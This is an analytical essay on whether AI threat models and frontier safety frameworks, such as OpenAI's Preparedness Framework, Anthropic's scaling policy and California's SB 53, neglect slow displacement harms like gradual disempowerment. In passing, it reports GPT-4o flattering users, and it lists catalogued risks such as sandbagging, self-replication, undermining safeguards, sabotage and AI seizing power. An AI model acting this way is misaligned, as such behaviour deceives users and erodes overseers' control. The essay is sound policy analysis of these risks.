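# Do AI threat models anticipate familiar dangers and miss harms from other categories?

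## What does it mean for a threat model to miss a harm from another category?

An AI threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI could lead to a particular harm. Companies that build the most capable AI systems use threat models to decide which dangers to test for before a release, and governments use them to decide what to demand of those companies. Most of the effort goes to a short list of catastrophes: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, which is when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Critics think the list leans towards dangers that resemble past ones. They worry about harm that would come about because AI does more and more of what people used to do, without any weapon or break-in.

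A maker of compact cameras could study every new model from other camera makers and still lose its customers to the smartphone, which removed the reason to carry a separate camera. A safety team that tests whether a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen might be in a similar position if the worst harm involves no pathogen. For example, employers might stop needing most of their staff, who would then lose the bargaining power that came with being needed. This comparison shows only that such a miss is possible and is not evidence that AI developers are making one.

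### Threat models, taxonomies and registers

The term "threat model" comes from computer security, and that origin still influences how it is defined. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, defines threat modelling as a process for finding vulnerabilities in an AI model or system and anticipating how it could be "exploited, misused, or otherwise cause harm". An analyst who starts from vulnerabilities will tend to find attackers and faults. If employers replace their staff with a system that works as its maker intended, there is no vulnerability to find, and the definition covers the harm to those workers only through the phrase "otherwise cause harm".

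Philosophers have used the term more widely. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) describes a threat model as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. Bales compares this to NASA's planning for a space mission, in which engineers look for failures plausible enough to deserve attention without having to show that any will happen. By that standard, a safety team misses a harm when it does not examine a plausible path to it, whether or not the harm occurs.

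People easily confuse a threat model with a risk taxonomy or a risk register. A risk taxonomy sorts dangers into categories; Bengio and colleagues, for instance, sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A risk register is an official list of dangers, usually scored for likelihood and impact, that a government or company uses to decide what to prepare for. For falling wages, a taxonomy might contain only the entry "labour market impacts". A threat model would spell out the steps, as Bales does in brief: AI takes over intellectual work, robots take over physical work, employers need fewer people, and wages fall or unemployment rises. A register would add a score and perhaps the name of the official responsible. A taxonomy can list a harm for years without anyone building a threat model for it.

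A like-for-like danger is a danger of the same kind as one already known. Bales cites a government figure that the WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, so an AI system that helps criminals mount more such attacks is a like-for-like danger. Displacement harm arises because AI takes over roles people held, without any attack or single accident. Its most far-reaching version is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them. Some dangers fit neither term, such as an AI system seizing power against its makers' wishes, which would be a new kind of danger but still an attack.

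### Unlisted, untracked, unheeded

Someone who says that an institution "missed" a danger may mean any of three failures, which need very different remedies: nobody listed the danger, somebody listed it but nobody measured it, or somebody measured it but nobody acted.

*Astra* (2026), a taxonomy of AI safety risks in India's digital public goods, has 37 classes of risk. It deliberately leaves economy-wide job loss outside its scope, along with a decades-long decline in memory and reasoning as people hand mental work to AI. It excludes job loss because economic models project it but nobody can yet verify it in present deployments. That rule is defensible for a list meant to stay close to observed harm, but it will also exclude almost any slow harm until the harm is well advanced.

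Other omissions are unexplained. Several developers publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out which severe risks they test their most advanced models for and what they will do about them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 10% for justifying its exclusions, because the developer left out loss of control without explaining why. A framework can therefore omit a well-known danger. A gap in one document also doesn't prove that the whole field has the same gap. Bengio and colleagues deliberately dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage from their 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and to complement other bodies' work on broader concerns.

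A tracked risk is one for which a framework requires regular measurement and safeguards, and many dangers that people discuss are never tracked. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT service, then withdrew the change because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed what they said, true or not. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on sycophancy*, a post-mortem from May 2025, that staff had discussed this risk "for a while" and that no deployment evaluation tracked it. Trials with a small number of users had gone well, but testing whether people like a model is a poor way to detect flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* sets the admission beside the company's public promise of "rigorous measurement".

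*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes the plainest case of a danger that was detected and then ignored, a crash in early 2018 in which an Uber self-driving car killed a person. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' vehicles, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. A longer list of hazards would not have saved the victim, because the car had already detected the danger.

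According to West's summary in *Predicting the unpredictable*, the management scholars Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman divide the prevention of foreseeable surprises into recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation. Their scheme matches the division fairly well. Critics who say that AI threat models omit whole categories of harm are talking mostly about recognition and prioritisation. If a government has good figures on displacement and does nothing, that is a failure of mobilisation rather than of its threat model.

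### Unfamiliar dangers and slow ones

People who complain that threat models favour familiar dangers often also complain that the models favour sudden ones. The examples below show that a danger can have either property without the other.

| | Sudden | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Criminals use AI to shut down a hospital's computers | Machines replace workers in one trade after another |
| Unfamiliar | An AI system seizes power | People lose influence over institutions that no longer need them |

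Familiarity alone cannot explain which risks developers prepare for. Several developers list loss of control or its early signs among the risks they test for, although no AI system has ever taken over a country. Machines have been putting people out of work since the power loom, yet none of the dozen frameworks that Bengio and colleagues tabulate covers job loss.

Speed is a better basis for the categories, and there is a philosophical literature on it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis with an "accumulative" one. In the first, an abrupt, large-scale event ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the second, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a shock triggers an irreversible collapse. The decisive view had nearly become the definition of a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who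 defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and does not count a series of events that do great harm only when added together. Anyone who uses this definition excludes slow catastrophes from the start.

Even so, a harm that develops slowly may end suddenly. On the accumulative hypothesis, the last stage may be very fast, and an observer who watches only for the shock will blame it rather than the build-up that preceded it. Some taxonomies make this problem worse. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) puts "Social Cognition and Structural Risks", whose effects build up over time, in a different class from "Catastrophic and Existential Risks", whose consequences could be severe. A harm that builds up over time and ends in catastrophe belongs in both, and an analyst who works through one class at a time could easily treat it as the milder kind. Displacement can also be fast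 within a single company, which could replace a call centre's staff in a month, though such decisions take years to spread through an economy.

### Earlier versions of the complaint

Scholars of catastrophe were making this argument before chatbots were in wide use. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, objected that research on human extinction concentrated on spectacular hazards such as supervolcanoes, nuclear war and misaligned AI. They borrowed a formula from disaster studies:

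Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside source of danger, vulnerability is a weakness in society that lets the hazard do damage, and exposure is where the two meet. An earthquake kills few people where the buildings can withstand the shaking, or where nobody lives near the fault. Cooke, in an introduction to disaster research for forecasters, warns against plugging numbers into formulas of this type, which serve to show what risk consists of. The formula still shows that risk can grow without a new hazard, because a weakened society can succumb to a shock it would once have survived. Among the trends in AI that might weaken society, Liu and colleagues named computational propaganda and unemployment caused by automation. They thought neither would lead directly to catastrophe, but that both could damage the cooperation people need to prevent one. They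 criticized their field for studying too few paths to catastrophe, not for studying the wrong ones.

*Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* (Kuhlemann, 2018) divides catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy". In Cooke's summary, a sexy risk has a clear home in some academic discipline, a sudden onset and a technological cause or cure. An unsexy risk is messy to study, builds up gradually and stems from ordinary human behaviour, and people's idea of what is normal shifts along with it. Hostile AI takeover is a sexy risk, which again shows that a sudden danger need not be a familiar one. In a recorded talk, *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks* (2019), Kuhlemann added that people often re-characterise an unsexy risk as something else. For example, an official can file displacement by AI under employment policy, and a safety team can then regard it as somebody else's job. Kuhlemann's leading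 example of an unsexy risk was overpopulation, a doubtful choice when birth rates are falling across most of the world, and a danger can be slow and neglected without being grave.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe brought the argument to AI policy. Analysts at the time divided AI risk into misuse, where a person does harm with the technology, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. In their view, both categories direct attention to the last step of a causal chain. They proposed also taking a "structural" perspective, which means examining how a technology changes the situation in which everyone makes decisions. They used the First World War as an example. On one prominent account, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute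 how much the railways mattered. For AI, they mentioned labour displacement, which happens if AI makes it more attractive to replace labour with capital.

By their argument, one can also test whether a harm is structural by asking if the danger would have gone away had one person behaved better. A terrorist attack fails this test because it wouldn't happen if the terrorist decided against it. Harm from automation can pass, since one employer who declines to automate changes very little if its competitors go ahead.

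### Why past warnings are hard to score

A natural way to test the complaint is to check whether old warnings and lists included the harms that later occurred. Four difficulties complicate this test, and they do not all bias the result in the same direction.

Hindsight makes a miss look more foolish than it was. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic model, some expert testers remarked that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. That remark reads like a clear warning now that OpenAI has withdrawn the model, but at the time it was a vague impression that conflicted with good test results. An auditor would need to know how many equally vague impressions turned out not to indicate a problem.

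Warnings can also look false because people heeded them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The worst predictions of ozone loss did not come true, but it would be unreasonable to count them as errors. The same problem applies to weapons and cyberattacks in today's frameworks. If the safeguards work, the predicted harms will not occur, and the warnings could look false.

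The longer a list of risks is, the more likely it is to match an event by chance. *Astra* has 37 classes of risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each class had an independent 5% chance of matching some notable event in a given year. The chance of at least one match would be 1 − 0.95³⁷, or about 85%. For a list of four, it would be about 19%. The longer list would look far more prescient even though its compilers knew no more about any single danger. A fair audit therefore has to count the entries that did not come true and check whether the one that did was near the top of the list or near the bottom.

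The last difficulty is deciding how broad the categories should be. Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that arise from how AI changes "human behaviour, organisational practices, or societal structures", and it is hard to think of a social effect of AI that this would exclude. Such breadth is harmless in a chapter heading, and the chapter goes on to discuss labour markets and human autonomy in detail. In an audit, it would let a forecaster claim almost anything as a success. Very narrow categories have the opposite problem. Bales points out that one could split the harm from disinformation into Monday's and Tuesday's, and an auditor who divided categories that finely would find that every forecaster had missed nearly everything. An old warning is worth scoring only if it named a mechanism and an outcome specific enough that it could have turned out wrong.

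## Which AI dangers do companies and laws track, and which do they leave out?

A company's frontier safety framework lists the dangers it will test for, so outsiders can check what is missing. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023 and 11 companies followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. GovAI also describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Legislators therefore adopted some of the companies' ideas about what counts as a serious AI danger, and dangers that the frameworks omit can easily be left out of the law too.

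### How OpenAI chooses its categories

OpenAI and Meta stand out among developers for publishing the criteria by which they include a danger, and OpenAI drew partly on Meta's. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated in April of that year, the company tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a chain of causes by which frontier AI leads to severe harm.
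2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or borrow tests of a model's capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021. An outcome also counts as new if AI makes it possible on a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a different kind of attacker.
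5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI deliberately set a high threshold for severity so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. It says its wider "safety stack" deals with many harms below that threshold.

Three capabilities currently meet OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research, including research on the system itself. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each. In biology, a model is "High" if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without a human. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical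 models also need them during development.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that a model called Astra had become the company's first to reach Critical for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported that OpenAI had paused some training and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework because its models were nearing the Critical thresholds, so the criteria above may change. For now, a danger on the list can hold up the company's main business, so it matters which dangers are included.

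OpenAI keeps a second list of "research categories", capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It promises to develop threat models and tests for them. The five categories are acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperforming on tests, surviving and spreading autonomously, undermining safeguards, and helping to make nuclear or radiological weapons. None concerns jobs, dependence on AI or political influence.

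OpenAI's written criteria do not favour familiar dangers. The "net new" criterion excludes harm that people could already do as easily without AI, and OpenAI defines Critical capabilities as those that create a new kind of threat with "no ready precedent". But the unprecedented threats it describes are mostly new pathogens and new cyberattacks, with self-improvement the exception. Security officials have worried about pathogens and cyberattacks for decades, so new ones are still like-for-like dangers in the sense used here.

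### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, describes catastrophic risks as risks of the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The description includes no casualty figure. It also doesn't require the harm to come from a single event, so a slow harm could fit.

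Anthropic's thresholds are more specific. They include help with known chemical and biological weapons, and help with new ones whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Another covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily, and give so much access, that sabotage by the systems could make a later global catastrophe much more likely. A further threshold covers AI that automates research in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power.

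The last two thresholds come close to covering job displacement. Anthropic considers the research threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI-driven progress accelerates dramatically. The company is therefore committed to monitoring whether AI can replace its own research workforce. But its concern is sabotage and runaway progress, and the policy has no threshold for the effect on the bargaining power of the people replaced.

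Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined domain for automated AI research and misalignment. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets its "critical capability levels" at the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. In April 2026, Google added lower levels for less extreme risks in two of the domains.

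Google's framework treats a model that reaches none of the levels as an acceptable risk for further development and release. No level concerns employment, so the number of jobs a model could do would not in itself affect that judgement. Google mentions "structural risks" as one way automated research could lead to severe harm, but sets no level for them. It says that other company policies deal with other risks, and that it continues to look for further domains where severe risks may arise.

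The manipulation domain dates from September 2025 and covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically "over the course of interactions", resulting in severe harm (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Five months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion, much the same danger, from its own framework. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review, criticised this decision because OpenAI did not even make persuasion a research category.

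Meta starts from outcomes it wants to prevent and describes scenarios that could produce them, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. One outcome is an AI system carrying out an entire break-in of a large company's network by itself, even though the company has installed every software update and follows best practice. Only Meta and xAI published such concrete scenarios or causal pathways. Meta's method would suit displacement well because it requires an analyst to write down the intermediate steps, but someone would first have to add displacement to the list of outcomes.

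### What the laws count

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and they face a fine of up to $1 million each time they violate it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, arising from "a single incident". The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

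In dollars, California's threshold is less than a hundredth of OpenAI's. But California requires the harm to come from a single incident, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not. California's law can therefore cover dangers far too small for OpenAI's framework and exclude enormous ones whose harm is spread over many incidents.

OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), addresses its legal duties under SB 53 and the EU's rules. It lists cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for all of these except manipulation, where its approach "remains exploratory". It thinks monitoring after release may work better against manipulation than testing before release. OpenAI also calls its risk tiers for loss of control exploratory, except those for self-improvement.

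In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which specifies the same four risks and requires signatories to look for others. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy from the AI evaluation group METR, shows how a company might do this. The policy counts a risk as systemic if it could reasonably be expected to cause large-scale harm to people's health and security, their basic rights or "society at large". It commits the company to assessing the four main risks and identifying any others.

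This is displacement's best chance of entering a legal framework. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, and an appendix to the Code includes economic security and concentration of power among the risks a developer might consider. But the developer decides whether any of them is serious enough to add. OpenAI's governance framework, which is also the public summary of its policy under the Code, lists only the four specified risks. The duty to look for others has therefore added nothing to the public list, though OpenAI may have told the EU's AI Office more than it published.

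### Three harms, two sets of rules

Three invented cases illustrate the differences. In the first, someone with basic laboratory training uses a model to make a known pathogen, and the outbreak kills 5,000 people. In the second, 60 people die in separate incidents over a year, each after a chatbot encouraged a vulnerable user to do something dangerous. In the third, over fifteen years, employers hand so much work to AI that most employees can no longer win better pay by threatening to leave.

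The table shows how OpenAI's criteria and SB 53 would apply to each case. Several entries are judgement calls because neither OpenAI nor California has ruled on these cases.

| Test | Pathogen | 60 separate deaths | Lost bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Not at the required scale | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| Severe | Yes | No | Disputable |
| Net new | Yes | Disputable | Yes, because of its scale |
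| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Yes | Only if nobody can reverse it |
| SB 53 | Yes | No | No |

The pathogen easily meets the criteria. State laboratories could make dangerous pathogens long before 2021, but novices could not, so the danger is net new. It is also measurable, because OpenAI's tests cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to the release, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. A model that answers such questions well would probably really help a novice. Under SB 53, the outbreak counts as a single incident in which a model gave expert-level help with a weapon.

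The chatbot deaths fall far short of OpenAI's severity criterion. At 60 a year, they would take more than 30 years to reach 2,000. California's threshold is 50, but the law still would not count them because they happened in separate incidents. A lawyer might argue that the release of one faulty model was the incident, but encouraging users in conversation does not easily fit any of the conduct the law lists. The case would have qualified if the same model had helped to kill the same 60 people in a single chemical weapon attack.

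OpenAI's criteria don't exclude lost bargaining power for being gradual, because a slow harm can count as irremediable. If wages fall for ten years but voters can still tax the gains from AI and share them out, a remedy exists and the harm doesn't meet the criterion. Only the more extreme version, gradual disempowerment, clearly meets it, because people lose their political influence along with their jobs and can no longer obtain a remedy.

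It is harder to tell whether a fall in wages would be severe enough, because OpenAI doesn't define "economic damage". In an economy that pays $10 trillion a year in wages, a 3% fall would cost workers $300 billion a year, enough to meet OpenAI's figure. But much of that money might go to shareholders, or to customers through lower prices, and an economist who looked only at total output might find no damage.

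Workers' loss of bargaining power most clearly fails the requirement that a harm be measurable. A test can show that a model does an accountant's work, but not how many firms will dismiss their accountants, whether those people will find other work, or how unions and legislators will respond. The same model could leave workers far worse off in one country than in another, so a test of the model alone does not "closely track" the harm. Tests for biological weapons similarly do not show whether anybody wants to start an epidemic. OpenAI accepts that gap, perhaps because one malicious person is enough to start one, whereas lost bargaining power depends on the decisions of millions of employers, workers and voters.

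Lost bargaining power meets none of SB 53's criteria. It does not arise from a single incident or damage property, and it does not involve a model doing any of the things the law lists.

### Who searches for dangers that are not on the list?

A company cannot list a danger it has not thought of, but it can commit to look for new ones. The non-profit SaferAI checked for such commitments in its December 2025 audit, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework received 0% if it did not mention the practice and 100% if it met the highest standard. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

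All 12 developers scored between 0% and 10% on processes for finding new risk domains. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 suggested that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said that it might test for "emerging risks". None described a procedure for finding a category missing from its list. Nine of the 12 monitored two to four domains, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining what they had left out.

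OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, included a process for identifying unknown categories of catastrophic risk. The 2025 version says that OpenAI will review its tracked categories periodically or when it learns significant new information, which is a weaker commitment than a standing search for unknown categories.

The audit is good evidence of what companies promised but much weaker evidence of what they do. SaferAI scored only the frameworks, so a company could look hard for new dangers and get no credit. The researchers mention that Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but they could not tell from that whether the practice had continued. A company could also get credit for a promise it did not keep. xAI committed to sharing test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the document that would have contained them.

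SaferAI also found that a developer that adopted the best practice of each of its competitors would still have scored only 54%. The scoring involved judgement, and SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Some of the scores are now out of date, because Anthropic has since rewritten the May 2025 policy that SaferAI assessed, and Google published its current version in April 2026. Google would probably still score low on this criterion, because it says it intends to keep looking for other domains but doesn't describe how.

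### Where slow harms drop out

Displacement is missing even though Bengio and colleagues cover it, as does the AI Risk Repository, a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For the repository's first edition, in 2024, Slattery and colleagues collected 777 risks from 43 documents and sorted them into seven domains and 23 subdomains. About 73% of the documents mentioned some socioeconomic or environmental harm, slightly more than the 68% that mentioned malicious use.

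Those percentages cover broad domains, and a document that mentioned only pollution would count towards the 73%, so they are a poor measure of how much thought researchers gave to displacement. But the subdomains include loss of human agency and declining job quality, and anyone who consulted the database would have come across both.

Companies leave out slow harms later, when they decide which of the listed dangers to measure. Google says its staff consider a wide range of risks, using internal taxonomies and outside research, and then select the domains where they think severe harm is most likely. Anthropic likewise describes catastrophe broadly, then sets a few specific thresholds. If this is a failure, it is one of prioritisation rather than recognition in Watkins and Bazerman's scheme. SB 53, by contrast, has a definition that excludes slow harms before anyone can weigh them against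 other dangers.

OpenAI responds that it deals with less severe risks and other kinds of risk elsewhere. It says it studies the persuasive and emotional effects of its models, bans their use for political campaigning, and investigates influence operations. Its June 2026 public policy agenda also has a separate heading for "Workforce and economic transition" (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic similarly points to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

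The answer is partly right. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o although no tracked category covered sycophancy, so a danger outside the framework can still lead to action. But the other policies do not fully replace tracking. When a model reaches a High threshold, OpenAI may not release it until the safeguards are ready. If OpenAI found that the same model would put many people out of work, the framework would not block its release. Managers could act on the finding, but no rule would require them to. The policy agenda itself lists the workforce under "AI resilience in a changing world" and frontier models under "Safety".

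### What predicts which dangers companies track?

Critics usually attribute the omissions to unfamiliarity. If that were right, companies would track the dangers with the clearest precedents and neglect the rest. The next table compares that explanation with three others. The ratings are rough. "Developer can block it" means the developer could do much to stop its own models from contributing to the harm.

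| Danger | Precedent | Sudden | Testable before release | Developer can block it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google track it |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely | OpenAI and Google track it |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Poorly | Largely | Google covers it; research category at OpenAI |
| Loss of control | No | Possibly | Partly | Largely | All three track parts of it |
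| Manipulation | Yes | Rarely | Partly | Partly | Google tracks it; OpenAI lists it for legal purposes |
| Lost bargaining power | Yes | No | Poorly | Hardly | None of the three tracks it |

Familiarity is a poor predictor of which dangers are tracked. Loss of control is one counterexample, and nuclear weapons are another. They are probably the most familiar catastrophic danger, yet OpenAI demoted them to a research category in 2025. It considered nuclear risks likely to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, but it could not study them fully because the necessary knowledge is secret. It also cited physical obstacles, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, so the difficulty of measuring the risk was not its only reason.

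Measurability better explains which dangers companies track, and it even influences how they deal with loss of control. OpenAI tracks self-improvement, for which it has dedicated tests, but says its threat models for autonomous replication are not yet mature enough to track that risk. Anthropic's research threshold could in principle cover energy, robotics and weapons, but its evaluations focus on AI research for now, partly because that field is "more tractable to assess". Cohere excluded nuclear and self-replication risks because it considered the studies of them methodologically immature.

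But the difficulty of measuring displacement cannot explain why OpenAI leaves it out altogether. OpenAI created the research categories partly for dangers that need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, and displacement seems to qualify, at least in its extreme, irreversible form.

SB 53 depends heavily on whether harm is sudden, and its single-incident rule decides two of the three invented cases. The companies give suddenness less weight. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement can involve an acceleration lasting several months, and the company justified tracking self-improvement as a "potentially irremediable" risk. Google's manipulation level covers changes that build up over repeated conversations.

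Most of the remaining differences between the dangers that are tracked and those left out depend on what the developer can do about them. OpenAI divides its safeguards into those against a malicious user and those against a misaligned model. It can stop a release, ban a user, restrict what the model may do or train it to refuse. Neither kind of safeguard applies when an employer replaces staff with a model that works as intended, because the employer is not malicious and the model is not misaligned. OpenAI would have to refuse to sell the product for ordinary work. It gave a related reason for removing persuasion from the dangers it tracks, saying that many of the challenges needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

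The law also influences which dangers companies track. OpenAI removed manipulation from its voluntary framework but includes it in the one it wrote to meet its legal obligations, because the EU's Code specifies it. Google added manipulation to its framework two months after the EU published the Code, although Flynn and colleagues attributed the change to the company's own research.

These comparisons rest on six dangers and three companies that read one another's frameworks, so they are far from a statistical test. OpenAI also published its criteria more than a year after its first list of tracked categories, and may have written them partly to fit dangers it already meant to track. The criteria still had some effect, since the revision that introduced them also removed persuasion and demoted nuclear weapons.

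Developers' commercial interests would predict much the same list of dangers as their ability to act on them. Refusing to help with pathogens loses a company few customers, but refusing to automate office work would lose it a large part of its market. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run in 2026 over a tracked danger, and its willingness to accept a real setback is evidence against the most cynical reading. But the delay was temporary, and no developer has yet faced a tracked danger that it could reduce only by permanently giving up ordinary paying customers.

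## How could AI cause a catastrophe by displacing people instead of attacking them?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the best-known account of catastrophe by displacement in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose control of their civilisation even if AI improves in small steps and no AI system ever tries to seize power. The process would begin with customers buying AI systems that work as advertised. People would lose control because AI becomes a more competitive substitute for them in almost everything institutions need them for, including work, decision-making, art and companionship.

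The idea was slow to reach the public. In October 2026, 21 months after the paper appeared, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* introduced it to a general audience. A headline reflects an editor's guess about what readers know, not a survey of them, but few editors would have used that one for an article about AI and biological weapons.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

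Companies and governments treat people well partly because the law requires it and their leaders think it right. Kulveit and colleagues stress a different reason: institutions cannot function without people. A company needs staff who turn up for work, and a broadcaster needs an audience. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and enough public consent for its orders to have effect. People can therefore bargain with these institutions by threatening to stop cooperating.

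AI weakens that threat once it does the same work better or more cheaply. Managers, ministers and editors come under pressure to use fewer people, and those who refuse lose out to those who agree. For example, a law firm that keeps its junior lawyers out of loyalty has to charge more than a rival that doesn't, and its clients may leave. The firm that automates has less reason to care whether the city has contented, well-trained young lawyers, even if nobody involved dislikes people.

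Workers have lost bargaining power to machines before, and many recovered it by moving to other trades or by voting for protection. Kulveit and colleagues expect those remedies to stop working because the pressures in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another. If voters want a law to protect jobs, the companies that profit from replacing workers have an incentive to oppose it, and each round of automation gives them more money for lobbying and influencing public opinion. AI may also give governments much more influence over what people read and watch, which would make it harder for citizens to organise.

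The argument depends heavily on the extent to which people are treated well because they are needed. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions have stayed stably aligned with human interests only because they needed human participation. Pensioners are a possible counterexample, since rich countries spend enormous sums on them after they stop working, but pensioners also vote and live in states that depend on their working children and neighbours. No country has yet been in a position where it needed almost none of its citizens, so there is no direct evidence of how it would treat them.

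### A state that stops living off wages

Kulveit and colleagues say that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, for example, would have little incentive to make sure that citizens are represented. Suppose that a country taxes all income at 30%, and that AI doubles national income while cutting total wages by two-thirds. The state would collect twice as much tax overall but two-thirds less from wages, so it would depend much less on its workers for revenue.

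| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $600 billion | $200 billion |
| Profits of AI companies | $0 | $1,400 billion |
| Other profits | $400 billion | $400 billion |
| Tax revenue | $300 billion | $600 billion |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 10% |
| Share of revenue from AI profits | 0% | 70% |

The government now has twice as much money and could afford to treat everyone better, but it has less financial reason to do so. For example, suppose a schools programme costs $10 billion a year and eventually raises wages by 10%. Before AI, it would add $60 billion to wages and $18 billion to tax revenue, more than paying for itself. After AI, it would add only $20 billion to wages and $6 billion to revenue, so the treasury would lose $4 billion a year.

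Displacement would also shift leverage over the government from workers to AI companies. If every worker went on strike for a month before AI displaced workers, the government would lose $15 billion in wage taxes, or 5% of its annual revenue, and most companies' profits would suffer too. After displacement, the same strike would cost the government $5 billion, or 0.8% of its annual revenue. AI companies that threatened to move abroad would put 70% of government revenue at risk, so a finance minister would have good reason to listen to them first.

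These figures don't show that the government would stop listening to voters, because voters could still remove it at the next election. To ignore them safely, it would have to rig the election or persuade people to vote against their own interests, and it would need police and soldiers willing to enforce unpopular orders. AI would therefore have to replace people in policing and persuasion as well as in ordinary work before the government could safely ignore voters.

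Governments with large oil revenues offer a partial comparison. Saudi Arabia holds no national elections, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that representation can survive when a government has income that doesn't come from wages, if strong institutions already exist. Norway is only a mild test of displacement, though, because most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, and people staff the army and ministries.

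### How the accumulative and polycrisis accounts differ

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis involves much less displacement. In it, many small disruptions weaken society until a shock brings it down. She illustrates it with a story set in 2035, the "perfect storm MISTER", named after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, trust erosion, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. People can no longer tell deepfakes from real recordings, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch everyone. The economic part concerns deceptive financial products and trading algorithms that make markets more volatile. Finally, a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents.

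In this scenario, AI causes local damage in a few important systems, and the damage spreads because each system affects the others. The AI does not need access to every important system, unlike the paperclip-making superintelligence of older thought experiments. The event that triggers the collapse is a familiar kind of danger that OpenAI and Google already track, but their tests would not show how weak society had become.

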